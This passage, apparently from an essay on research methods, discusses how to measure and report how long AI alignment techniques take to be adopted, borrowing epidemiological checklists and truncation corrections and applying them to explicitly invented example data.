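Some questions can be answered without data on techniques that were never adopted. One well-dated case, such as the instruction hierarchy, is enough to prove that fast adoption is possible, at least when a company adopts its own method.

Studying only successes is also enough to describe the stages of adoption. For their seven medical case histories, Hanney and colleagues began with nearly 200 events that might mark progress and cut the list to 11, such as the recruitment of the first patient, the main publication and the first routine use. They preferred events with clear dates that researchers could generally find. They also let the stages overlap, since research on a treatment often continues after doctors start using it.

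An alignment version could record the dates of the first experiment, public description, internal use, release and use in a frontier model. For deliberative alignment, these dates would show how much work came before the paper, which a lag of −3 months doesn't show. But dates from successful methods wouldn't show where most techniques fail. If those methods spent a year in internal testing, others might have failed in the first week or never reached testing.

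### A reporting checklist

An analyst of adoption lags can adapt checklists from epidemiology. The STROBE Initiative's *STROBE Statement* is a general checklist for studies that follow groups of people. The part reprinted in *Factors Predicting the Outcome in Patients With Acute Encephalitis Syndrome* covers the number of people at each stage of a study, missing data, follow-up time, and results before and after adjustment. Charniga and colleagues' checklist is specifically for delays, and adds the data, the code and the spread of the delays.

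It helps to report estimates both with and without the correction for truncation, because the difference can affect decisions. For early COVID-19 cases, the estimated average time from infection to symptoms was 3.49 days without the correction and 4.69 days with it. The correction raised the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14.

The table applies an adapted checklist to the hypothetical claim that "techniques take about two years to be adopted", using the invented data with a quarter of adoptions undisclosed.

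| Item | Question about "about two years" | Answer for the invented data |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | From what event to what event? | First public proposal to first use in a deployed frontier model |
| Source and date of the list | Who listed the candidates, and when? | The analyst listed all 160 proposals as they appeared, in years one to eight |
| Rules | What counts as a technique, and as use? | One entry per method; a company document has to link the method to a released model |
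| Counts in each state | How many techniques did companies adopt or not adopt, and how many are unknown? | Years 1–4: 30 adopted, 20 not adopted, 30 unknown. Years 5–8: 15 adopted, 65 with no known adoption |
| Follow-up | How slow could an adoption be and still count? | 5 to 8 years for the older half of the list, 1 to 4 for the newer half |
| Correction | Does the average allow for adoptions still to come? | 2.33 years without the truncation correction, 3 years with it |
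| Bounds | What share do companies adopt? | 37.5% to 75% within five years, or about 27% to 84% allowing for chance |
| Data and code | Can someone else check the result? | Both are public |

The analyst should also say which kind of average she used and how widely the lags vary, since no technique in the invented data takes "about two years". Morris and colleagues found that authors seldom report ranges, and that one review had reported another study's mean lags as medians.

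The analyst could accurately replace the original sentence with "Of 80 techniques with at least five years of follow-up, companies adopted between 37.5% and 75% within five years of proposal. Known adoptions took either one year or five. After correction for truncation, the average is 3 years, assuming that companies disclose fast and slow adoptions equally often." If she had data only on the successes, she could write "The 45 adoptions that companies have disclosed took an average of 2.3 years. This average leaves out slower adoptions that haven't happened yet. We don't know what share of techniques companies adopt."
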